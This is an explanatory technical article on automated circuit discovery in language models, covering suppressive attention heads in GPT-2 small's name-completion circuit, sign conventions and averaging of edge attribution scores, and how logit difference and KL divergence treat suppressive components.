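# Signed and Absolute Effect Scores and the Choice of Metric in Automated Circuit Discovery

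## Circuits, patching and components that work against the task

A circuit is the part of a neural network that researchers propose is responsible for one of its behaviours, such as completing a particular kind of sentence. Researchers found the early circuits in language models through long manual searches, disturbing one component after another and observing how the output changed. In automated circuit discovery, an algorithm does the search. It scores each connection in the network by how much some measure of the output changes when the connection carries the wrong information, and it keeps the connections whose scores pass a selection rule.

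Most components that a circuit search finds help the network reach the right answer, but some reliably lower its confidence in that answer by a large amount. These suppressive components are part of the computation, yet the same model and task can yield a circuit with or without them.

The standard example is a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model in which two components, heads 10.7 and 11.10, work against the correct name. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran their algorithm ACDC on this task. It missed both heads when it optimised one measure of the output (logit difference), and found them with another (KL divergence) only at very permissive settings. The rule for ranking scores matters too. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, point out that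 the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test for these methods, ranks connections by raw score for one of its two measures and by absolute score for the other. A connection with a large negative score therefore falls at the bottom of the raw ranking and near the top of the absolute one. Such settings are easy to overlook. Conmy and colleagues discuss alternatives to their metric in appendices, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the double ranking as a feature of the benchmark's implementation.

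### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information already at a position and add the result. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. A head's name gives its layer and its number, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

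Because everything enters the stream by addition, the network is easy to draw as a graph. A component v receives

input to v = token and position encoding + sum of the outputs of all earlier components u

and a researcher can change the one term that comes from u while leaving the others alone. That term is the edge from u to v. Heads far apart in the network have edges between them as well, since whatever a head in layer 2 writes is still in the stream at layer 9.

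The graph has no single correct level of detail. Its nodes can be whole heads and MLPs. A finer graph gives each head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Some studies also use separate nodes for each token position. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

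### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

Testing an edge requires two prompts: a clean one that brings out the behaviour, and a corrupted one that resembles it but gives the model no reason to produce the same answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the name-completion task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI). A pair in their style looks like this:

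- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should continue with "Mary", the one name that is not the subject of the last clause. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but uses three unrelated names. No name repeats, so no single name is the right continuation.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the clean prompt and overwrites one activation with the stored one. The model then recomputes everything downstream, and the researcher compares the output with that of the unpatched clean run. Overwriting a node's whole output changes what every later component receives from that node, while corrupting an edge changes it for only one of them.

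Patching requires choosing a replacement for the original activation. The simplest option is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used the mean activation over corrupted prompts built from the same sentence template. Conmy and colleagues prefer the activation from a single matching corrupted prompt, following an earlier argument that both zeros and means push the model into states it would never reach by itself. They also report that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

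Running a circuit alone means applying the same operation to every edge outside it. The full model still runs on the clean prompt, but those edges carry their activations from the corrupted prompt, so only the circuit transmits information about Mary and John. A good circuit still produces the behaviour under these conditions.

### Two ways to measure the output

At the last position, the model gives each token i in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

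The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the example prompt it is

z(Mary) − z(John) = log [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

The softmax denominator cancels, so no third token has any influence on it.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. With P the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q the circuit's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula does not include the correct answer, which is why the two metrics can disagree about a component that lowers the correct token's logit.

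### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt. It ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases and gave it a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI in GPT-2 small as a test bed, reports an accuracy of only about 80%. The two figures can both be right, because the 99.3% compares only the two names, while the lower figure presumably also counts a prompt as a failure when some other word is the top prediction.

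Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. To isolate a head's direct effect, they replaced its output with the one from a corrupted prompt and froze all the other heads at their clean values, so that the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. They then looked for the heads that feed into the ones that mattered for the output, and continued towards the input until they had identified 26 of the 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

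| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that information to locate the earlier occurrence |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
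| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are out of action |

The S-Inhibition heads in the table are promoting components, despite their name. They inhibit attention to the subject, "John", which helps the model output "Mary", so corrupting them lowers the logit difference. The suppressive heads in this circuit are 10.7 and 11.10.

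Wang and colleagues tested what these two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, write to the residual stream. For an ordinary Name Mover, they took the residual stream at a name's position early in the network and passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases for each Name Mover and in fewer than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, they flipped the sign of the weights and repeated the test. The name was then in the top five in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head. In effect, the two heads do the opposite of Name Movers and lower the logit of the name they attend to. They also lower the logit of the correct continuation on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the best guess is that the sequence continues as before.

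Removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 together raises the circuit's logit difference far more than removing either one alone. The full 26-head circuit, run alone, has a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's. This rises to 3.13 without 11.10, 3.27 without 10.7, and 4.07 without both. Once one head has lowered the name's logit, the other has little left to suppress, so removing a single head understates the pair's combined effect.

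A circuit without the two heads therefore performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain, exceeding the model by about as much as the full circuit falls short. A smaller, naive circuit with neither negative nor backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did.

The case for counting 10.7 and 11.10 as part of the circuit rests on two further criteria. Completeness asks that the circuit contain all the nodes the model uses for the task, and the test is to remove the same heads from circuit and model and see whether the two still behave alike. The naive circuit failed this easily, probably for want of the backup heads, since the model kept performing after removals that crippled the circuit. Minimality asks that each head make a difference once some other set of heads is gone:

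minimality score = | F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K) |

F is the mean logit difference, v is the head being tested and K is the set of heads already removed. With 11.10 in K, removing 10.7 raises F from 3.13 to 4.07, a change of 0.94. The corresponding change for 11.10 is 0.80. Both changes are more than a fifth of the model's total logit difference and well above those for many of the backup heads. The absolute value bars in the formula make a rise in performance count the same as a fall. If the test required performance to drop, both negative heads would have failed.

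The circuit may not describe the model accurately. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to find sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently. For some sets, the logit differences of the two diverged by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and they could not identify what these sets had in common. Conmy and colleagues, who evaluate their algorithm against this circuit (1,041 edges in their version), warn that such hand-made references probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

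### What head 10.7 does

Wang and colleagues speculated that heads that work against a model's correct answer might help it "hedge" and so avoid a heavy loss when it is wrong. A year later, in *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific operation. For example, when the text begins "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", which already appears in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to that "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

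The same operation explains the head's behaviour on IOI. The Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so 10.7 attends to it and pushes it down. Suppression helps in the proverb, where the repetition is a mistake, but in IOI the correct answer is always a repetition. The task therefore includes only prompts where suppression hurts, though not enough to change the model's top prediction.

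Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues computed how head 10.7 would change the logits if it attended to each vocabulary token in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also computed which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and in 95.7% of cases it was that same token. On real text, they sampled from the 5% of completions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted the description of copy suppression.

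To put one number on the explanation, they stripped the head down to the proposed mechanism. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of these only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They set the rest to average values. The share of the head's behaviour that the mechanism explains is then

1 − (KL divergence with the stripped-down head / KL divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)

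where both divergences are distances from the normal model's output. The result is 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The stripping procedure preserves 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss, but 45% of the absolute change in loss at each token. Helpful and harmful changes cancel in the net figure, and many do here because head 10.7 worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves it. The same is true of most heads in the last layers. The procedure also recovers more than half of the effect for many heads that have nothing to do with suppression, so 76.9% is less impressive than it sounds, although no other head scores as high. The account of when the head becomes active is weaker than the account of what it writes. When McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the head's attention purely from what the model was predicting, they recovered only 25% of the effect,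 and 61% after adjusting for related word forms and for individual tokens.

Head 11.10 has been studied less. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that the head also performs copy suppression, to a lesser extent.

### Why training might produce such heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, which they label speculative. The first is hedging. Raising an already confident prediction barely reduces the loss if the prediction is right and increases it a lot if it is wrong, so a head that lowers confidence could reduce the loss overall. In support, head 10.7 spreads out the model's output distribution and reduces its overconfidence, whereas most heads do the reverse. The second is that early layers learn a crude rule, that a word seen once is likely to come again, and suppressive heads form to correct it. The third is that negative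 heads may counteract a tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits.

The evidence does not show which of the three explanations is right. The heads rarely suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but all three explanations predict this. The shared matrix cannot fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in the Pythia models, which have separate matrices. The paper cautions that the reason a head forms early in training may differ from its use at the end.

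These results date from 2022 and 2023 and concern a small model, and later support for them is uneven. McDougall and colleagues looked for heads with the same attention signature in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on IOI. Conmy and colleagues mention harmful components in another circuit found by hand, for completing Python documentation. Nikankin and colleagues cite the negative heads as their example of components with negative scores but do not test them again. The main studies are also not fully independent, because Arthur Conmy is an author of the IOI, ACDC and copy suppression papers. Several kinds of measurement support the claim that GPT-2 small contains two strong heads that lower the correct name's logit. There is much less evidence for the 76.9% figure and for the explanations of where such heads come from.

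## What the sign of an effect score means

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 count as suppressive because the logit difference goes up when a researcher corrupts them. An automated search needs the same judgement about every edge, in the form of a number. Let M be a task metric for which higher is better, such as the logit difference, and let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. The effect score of an edge e is then

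s(e) = M(x) − M(x, with e carrying its activation from x′)

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5. If corrupting an edge lowers it to 3.1, the edge scores +0.4 and is promoting. If corrupting the edge raises it to 3.8, the edge scores −0.3 and is suppressive.

Measuring the effect score exactly takes one extra forward pass per edge per prompt. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 32 million passes, so most automated methods estimate the score instead.

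### How EAP estimates the score

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced the estimate that most later work builds on, edge attribution patching (EAP). Write z for the activation that the edge carries on the clean prompt and z′ for the one it carries on the corrupted prompt. Both are vectors. If we treat the metric as a function of this one activation and let the rest of the network respond, a first-order Taylor expansion around z gives

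M(z′) ≈ M(z) + (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇M(z)

where the gradient ∇M(z) lists how fast the metric changes as each entry of the activation changes. Moving M(z) to the left leaves the estimated effect of the corruption:

M(z′) − M(z) ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇M(z)

Suppose z = (2, 0), z′ = (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The activation changes by (−2, 1), and the dot product of this change with the gradient is −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3. EAP predicts that corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 1.3, so the edge is promoting and s(e) is about +1.3.

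The method takes little compute because the input to a component v is a sum, so a small change in the term from u affects the metric exactly as the same change in v's whole input would. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at v's input, and one backward pass gives that gradient for every v. After two forward passes (clean and corrupted) and one backward pass, each edge requires only one dot product. The estimate is useless where the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so plain EAP cannot be used with KL divergence.

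### The same edge with opposite signs

Syed and colleagues differentiate the metric, M, so promoting edges score negative and the edge in the example above scores −1.3. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the same product but differentiates a loss, L = −M, so the same edge scores +1.3, which agrees with s(e).

Sign conventions also vary among later papers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) subtracts the activations in the other order and differentiates the metric. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does the same, although it calls the logit difference a loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines the exact effect as the patched value minus the clean one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the sign changes between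 two methods in the same appendix, EAP and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient.

| Work | Score as written | Promoting edge or component |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | (corrupted − clean) × gradient of metric | negative |
| Hanna and colleagues | (corrupted − clean) × gradient of −metric | positive |
| Wu and colleagues | (clean − corrupted) × gradient of metric | positive |
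| Zhang and colleagues | (clean − corrupted) × gradient of logit or probability difference | positive |
| Méloux and colleagues | patched metric − clean metric | negative |
| Li and Subramani, EAP | (corrupted − clean) × gradient of the answer's log-probability | negative |
| Li and Subramani, RelP | (clean − corrupted) × modified gradient of the same | positive |

None of this affects a method that discards the sign. But a researcher who computes scores by the first formula and keeps the highest ones will get a circuit of suppressive edges.

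### One edge, one metric, one pair of prompts

Even under a fixed sign convention, the sign of an edge's effect score depends on the metric and the prompt. For example, copy suppression makes head 10.7 lower the metric on IOI but raise the metric logit(war) − logit(love) on the prompt "All's fair in love and".

The sign also depends on the corrupted prompt, because the score compares the edge's clean activation with its corrupted one. Suppose an edge adds 2 to the metric with its clean activation. If it would add 0 with the activation from one corrupted prompt, its score is +2. If it would add 3 with the activation from another, its score is −1, even though both the clean and corrupted activations favour the right answer.

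IOI studies differ in their choice of corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name, which reduces the mean logit difference from 3.80 to 0.03. Because "Mary" and the first "John" are unchanged, an edge that carries only information about which names occur early in the sentence has nearly the same activation in both runs and scores close to zero. The same edge could get a substantial score if the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, as in the Wang-style pair. Li and Subramani use a version of the benchmark that swaps the two names' roles, so the corrupted activations favour the wrong name, whereas those of Hanna and colleagues favour neither.

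### Direct and total effects

The effect score of an edge from u to v is a total effect, which includes every route from v to the output. Wang and colleagues instead isolated the direct effect by freezing the other heads. The EAP gradient also captures the total effect, because the backward pass sums the contributions of all routes from v.

The difference matters most around a suppressor. Take a toy network with the metric

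M = P − N, where N = 1 + u − w

P is a promoting component with the value 3, and N is a suppressor. The earlier components u and w both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, N = 1 and M = 2.

- Corrupting the edge from u to N gives N = 0 and M = 3. The edge scores −1. It feeds a suppressor, so it is suppressive.
- Corrupting the edge from w to N gives N = 2 and M = 1. The edge scores +1. It inhibits a suppressor, so it is promoting.

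Neither u nor w writes to the output, so their direct effects are zero. The sign of each node's effect on M is the product of the signs along its path through N. Since N lowers M, u has a negative effect because it raises N, and w has a positive effect because it lowers N.

If u also writes to the output, then M = P + u − N. The edge from u to the output scores +1, and the edge from u to N scores −1. Corrupting everything that u sends out leaves M unchanged, so u as a component scores 0. A search over components would therefore discard u, even though a search over edges would find two strong edges with opposite signs. Calling a head "suppressive" refers to the sign of its overall effect.

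Syed and colleagues grouped their IOI scores by the class of head each edge starts from. In the convention of s(e), edges from Name Movers are largely positive and edges from Negative Name Movers largely negative, as expected from the hand-made circuit. Edges from the Duplicate Token, Previous Token, Induction and S-Inhibition heads have scores centred on zero. Syed and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason, based on the toy network, is that these heads act through later heads. An edge that helps a Name Mover attend to "Mary" gets a positive score, while one that helps the Negative Name Mover 10.7 attend to "Mary" gets a negative score. Many of the edges may also be weak. Edges inside the hand-made circuit tend to have scores further from zero in both directions, and only six edges outside it score beyond ±0.25.

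### Averaging before selection

Circuits are supposed to describe a task, so researchers combine scores from many prompt pairs. Méloux and colleagues treat the score for one pair as an exact causal quantity and the score for the task as its expected value over all the pairs the task could produce. Averaging over a dataset estimates that expected value.

An average can hide a strong effect. Consider an edge that always raises the name that comes first in the sentence. When the first name is the right answer the edge is promoting, and when the second name is right it is suppressive. Say it scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. There are two ways to turn these scores into a measure of size:

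absolute value of the mean: | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | = 0

mean of the absolute values: ( |s₁| + … + |sₙ| ) / n = 1

EAP, in its usual form, averages the scores before taking the absolute value. Syed and colleagues write that they compute absolute scores over a set of pairs and take the mean, which leaves the order unclear, but Wu and colleagues explicitly describe averaging the scores over all samples and then keeping the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. The head importance score (HISP), an older pruning heuristic that Conmy and colleagues used as a baseline, takes absolute values before averaging. An edge that scores +0.5 on every sample ranks above the first-name edge under EAP's order and below it under HISP's.

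An absolute selection rule does not help here, because the score is already zero when the rule is applied. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this but has two drawbacks. Noise no longer cancels, so an edge with no effect, whose estimates scatter around zero with standard deviation σ, gets a score of about 0.8σ if the scatter is roughly normal. The score also loses its sign, which showed whether the edge was promoting or suppressive.

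A third order is to select components for each prompt before combining across prompts. Li and Subramani, who score heads, MLPs and individual neurons instead of edges, build a circuit for each prompt and keep the components that appear in at least a given share of these circuits. In one comparison, they used EAP-IG (described below) to select the top 10% of components per prompt and kept those that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit for whole heads and MLPs, but 3.9% for single neurons. Averaging neuron scores over prompts therefore combines scores from prompts that have few important neurons in common.

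Averaging scores over different sentence templates can also understate an edge's importance for some prompts. Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts one at a time in GPT-2 small and found two groups of templates whose circuits hardly overlapped, which shows that an edge can be important for one group and irrelevant for the other. They compared edges by absolute score, so their result does not show whether signs also differ between the groups.

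### Edges that change sign between samples

Nikankin and colleagues tested how stable the signs of averaged scores are by computing EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of the training data and counting the edges whose sign differed between samples. These edges made up 9.1% of the total for GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task. The counts exclude edges whose mean score was within 10⁻⁶ of zero, but that cutoff is so low that many of the unstable edges may still be too weak to enter any circuit of reasonable size.

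They treat the instability as a sign of noisy scores and filter the edges by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the one at hand:

1. From a dataset of N examples, draw N examples with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Repeat this until there are τ datasets. Nikankin and colleagues settled on τ = 10.
2. Compute every edge's score on each of the τ datasets.
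3. For each edge, take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its τ scores.
4. Form the interval μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ.
5. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, above it for positive μ and below it for negative μ. The edge's final score is μ.

The filter passes consistently suppressive edges as easily as consistently promoting ones. The selection rule then determines whether a suppressive edge is included in the circuit.

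The filter is also more lenient than the "95%" attached to its factor of 1.96 implies. The spread of bootstrap scores, σ, already estimates the uncertainty in a score computed on the full dataset, so the usual interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing σ by √10 narrows the interval to μ ± 0.62σ. With a threshold of zero, an edge with μ = 0.7σ passes, although about a quarter of resamples would give it the opposite sign if the scores are roughly normal. Ten resamples of such an edge would usually include both signs. Increasing τ makes the filter even more lenient, because it narrows the interval without adding data.

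Resampling also cannot distinguish noise from cancellation. The first-name edge scores +1 on some prompts and −1 on others, so its average over 1,000 prompts fluctuates around zero by about 0.03. That average changes sign between samples, so the filter would probably remove the edge despite its large effect on every prompt. Examining the scores for individual prompts would distinguish the two cases.

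### How far EAP is from real patching

The points so far assume exact scores, but EAP's scores are approximate. Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects on the docstring task, in which a small model with four attention layers completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they suggest means that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are.

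That second conclusion is doubtful. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets of scores have almost the same standard deviation. Weak agreement between them is therefore enough to produce a slope of about one half, even if scores in one set are not generally twice those in the other.

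EAP can substantially overstate the effect of an individual edge. Syed and colleagues took an extreme outlier and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. Fully corrupting the edge raised the logit difference slightly, so the edge is weakly suppressive. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then flattened, but EAP extends the initial slope linearly to the corrupted value, so it predicted a much larger rise. The edge would therefore rank far too high by absolute EAP score and far too low by signed score. The curves for the two other outliers they plot have the same shape, and both edges start at the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues think that a blend of two token embeddings is unlike any input the model normally receives.

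Inaccurate scores can still be useful for shortlisting edges. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues matched the hand-made circuit more closely by running EAP first and then running ACDC, which actually patches edges, on those that remained.

### What later estimators change

EAP uses the slope at one point, the clean prompt, and the metric may be flat there even if it changes a lot further along. EAP-IG, the variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts. With X and X′ for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

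(z′ − z)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(X′ + (k/m)(X − X′)), for k = 1 to m

where the gradient is again taken at the input to v. With m = 1 this is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes about five times as long.

Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the correlation between EAP-IG scores and true patching scores was above 0.8 and always higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's typical error was hardly smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges by absolute score was closer to the true ranking. EAP-IG was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for small circuits. A cruder method that averages only the slopes at the two ends did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

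Wu and colleagues identify a flaw in the way EAP-IG averages. It gives each blend the same weight, although the edge's activation may change slowly along one stretch of the path and quickly along another. They prove that, even in a simple sum of separate branches, EAP-IG can give a branch with a smaller patching effect the larger absolute score. Its sign can be wrong too. Suppose the prompt moves from corrupted to clean as α goes from 0 to 1, and the edge's activation is a = α². The metric rises by 1 per unit of a up to a = 0.5 and then falls by 2 per unit:

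true effect = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

EAP-IG ≈ 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 2 ≈ +0.12 (with many steps)

The activation spends 71% of the path below 0.5, so EAP-IG overweights the rising part and scores a suppressive edge as weakly promoting. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in activation over that step, which gives −0.5 here. In their tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across fresh prompt samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

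EAP-GP, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces EAP-IG's straight path. They found that for an IOI edge the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifth of that path, so several of EAP-IG's five steps contributed almost nothing. EAP-GP chooses each step by gradient descent, in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. With 97.5% of edges removed, its IOI circuit reached 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. EAP-GP took 233 seconds, EAP-IG 50 and EAP 13.

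However, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested both methods on two tasks, in a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one, and EAP-GP never outperformed EAP-IG. On IOI, the area under EAP-GP's faithfulness curve was negative for both models (−0.97 and −0.70), while EAP-IG scored 0.87 and 0.60. Assembling the circuit in a different way, which kept the edges connected, did not change the ranking.

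These comparisons measure how well whole circuits perform, and a circuit can perform well even when its edge scores are wrong. On a task where GPT-2 small names a word's category, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits scored with KL divergence outperformed circuits built from true patching effects. They took this as a reason for caution, since the estimate might have missed important heads that work against the right answer. For a suppressive edge, the safer check is to patch it and see whether the metric goes up.

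## How logit difference and KL divergence register a suppressive component

Patching an edge to see whether the metric goes up only works if the metric can move in both directions. Logit difference can rise or fall, but KL divergence from the full model starts at zero, its minimum, so corrupting the first edge cannot lower it.

### Logit difference has a direction

To produce the logits, the model multiplies the final residual stream r by a fixed matrix. If w(Mary) and w(John) are the parts of the matrix that belong to the two names, then

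z(Mary) − z(John) = (w(Mary) − w(John))ᵀ r

Since r is a sum of component outputs, each component adds its own amount to the logit difference. The relation is only approximately linear, because the model rescales the stream before this step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list this near-linearity as one of the metric's strengths in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference on IOI, whatever the other heads do. In contrast, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

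Suppose the model's logit difference is 3. Deleting an edge from the circuit means leaving it corrupted. Deleting a suppressor of strength 1 raises the logit difference to 4, so its effect score is −1, while deleting an equally strong promoter lowers it to 2, so its effect score is +1. By logit difference alone, the circuit without the suppressor scores better than the model.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the computation a circuit contains. Say a model's promoters add 6 to the logit difference and its suppressors subtract 3. A circuit with half of the promoting effect and no suppressors also has a logit difference of 3, so it appears to recover the model's full performance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. They mention KL divergence as a proposed remedy, because it rises with a deviation in either direction. But KL divergence compares outputs, so it would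 be zero for this circuit if the two names were the only possible tokens. It detects the missing components only if they also affect other tokens.

The sign of a logit-difference score can also mislead because the metric falls whether the correct name's logit drops or the wrong name's rises. General damage to the model tends to bring the two logits closer together, so an edge can score as promoting the correct name merely because corrupting it disrupts the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

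### A two-token calculation for KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL partly because it is never negative, whereas a change in logit difference can have either sign. KL also doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare against, so it applies to any next-token task. But it does not treat promoters and suppressors alike, even though every first deletion that alters the output raises it, as a small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates.

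Let the model choose between only two tokens, with logit difference L. The correct token's probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). If a deletion moves the logit difference to L′, the KL divergence is

KL = softplus(L′) − softplus(L) − p(L′ − L), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

This follows from the definition of KL because log p = L − softplus(L) and log(1 − p) = −softplus(L). For L = 3, p is 0.953, and the two deletions give

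- suppressor deleted, L′ = 4: 4.0181 − 3.0486 − 0.9526 ≈ 0.017
- promoter deleted, L′ = 2: 2.1269 − 3.0486 + 0.9526 ≈ 0.031

ACDC deletes an edge if doing so raises KL by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it would keep the promoter and delete the suppressor, although both shift the logit difference by 1. The suppressor would have to shift the logit difference by about 1.4 for its removal to raise KL as much as the promoter's does.

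The reason is that a confident model has little room to become more confident. Deleting the suppressor moves the correct token's probability from 0.953 to 0.982, while deleting the promoter moves it to 0.881. The gap between the two KL scores depends on the starting point:

| Model's logit difference | Probability of correct token | KL, suppressor deleted | KL, promoter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
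| 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |

At even odds, equal shifts in either direction produce the same KL. Below even odds the asymmetry reverses, and deleting the suppressor produces a larger KL than an equal shift in the other direction. The table also shows that either shift produces a much smaller KL when the model is nearly certain. An average of KL over prompts therefore comes mostly from the prompts on which the model is unsure.

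The example exaggerates the asymmetry for IOI. If a component changes only the logit of "Mary", the formula still holds, with p as the probability of "Mary" and L as its log-odds against the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a mean probability of 49%. At that probability, raising the logit by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.121, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.119. The bias against suppressors matters on prompts where the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and a large logit difference between two names does not guarantee that it does.

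Exact KL scores measured from the full model are never negative, so a signed rule and an absolute rule with the same threshold select the same edges. This holds only for the first deletion, because once a deletion has changed the circuit's output, a further deletion can bring that output closer to the full model's and lower KL.

### Small effects nearly vanish

For a small shift δ = L′ − L, the formula reduces to

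KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

The squared term is the same for positive and negative shifts, so the asymmetry comes from the next term in the expansion, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)δ³/6. For a confident model, 1 − 2p is negative, so this term lowers the score of a suppressor (positive δ) and raises the score of a promoter (negative δ).

Because KL grows roughly with the square of the shift in logit difference, it also separates strong edges from weak ones more sharply than logit difference does. An edge that shifts the logit difference by 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of one that shifts it by 1, but only about a hundredth of the KL, or roughly 0.0002 in the example with L = 3. Weak edges may still matter together. Ten such edges pushing the same way would shift the logit difference by 1, and their combined KL would be about ten times the sum of their separate KL scores.

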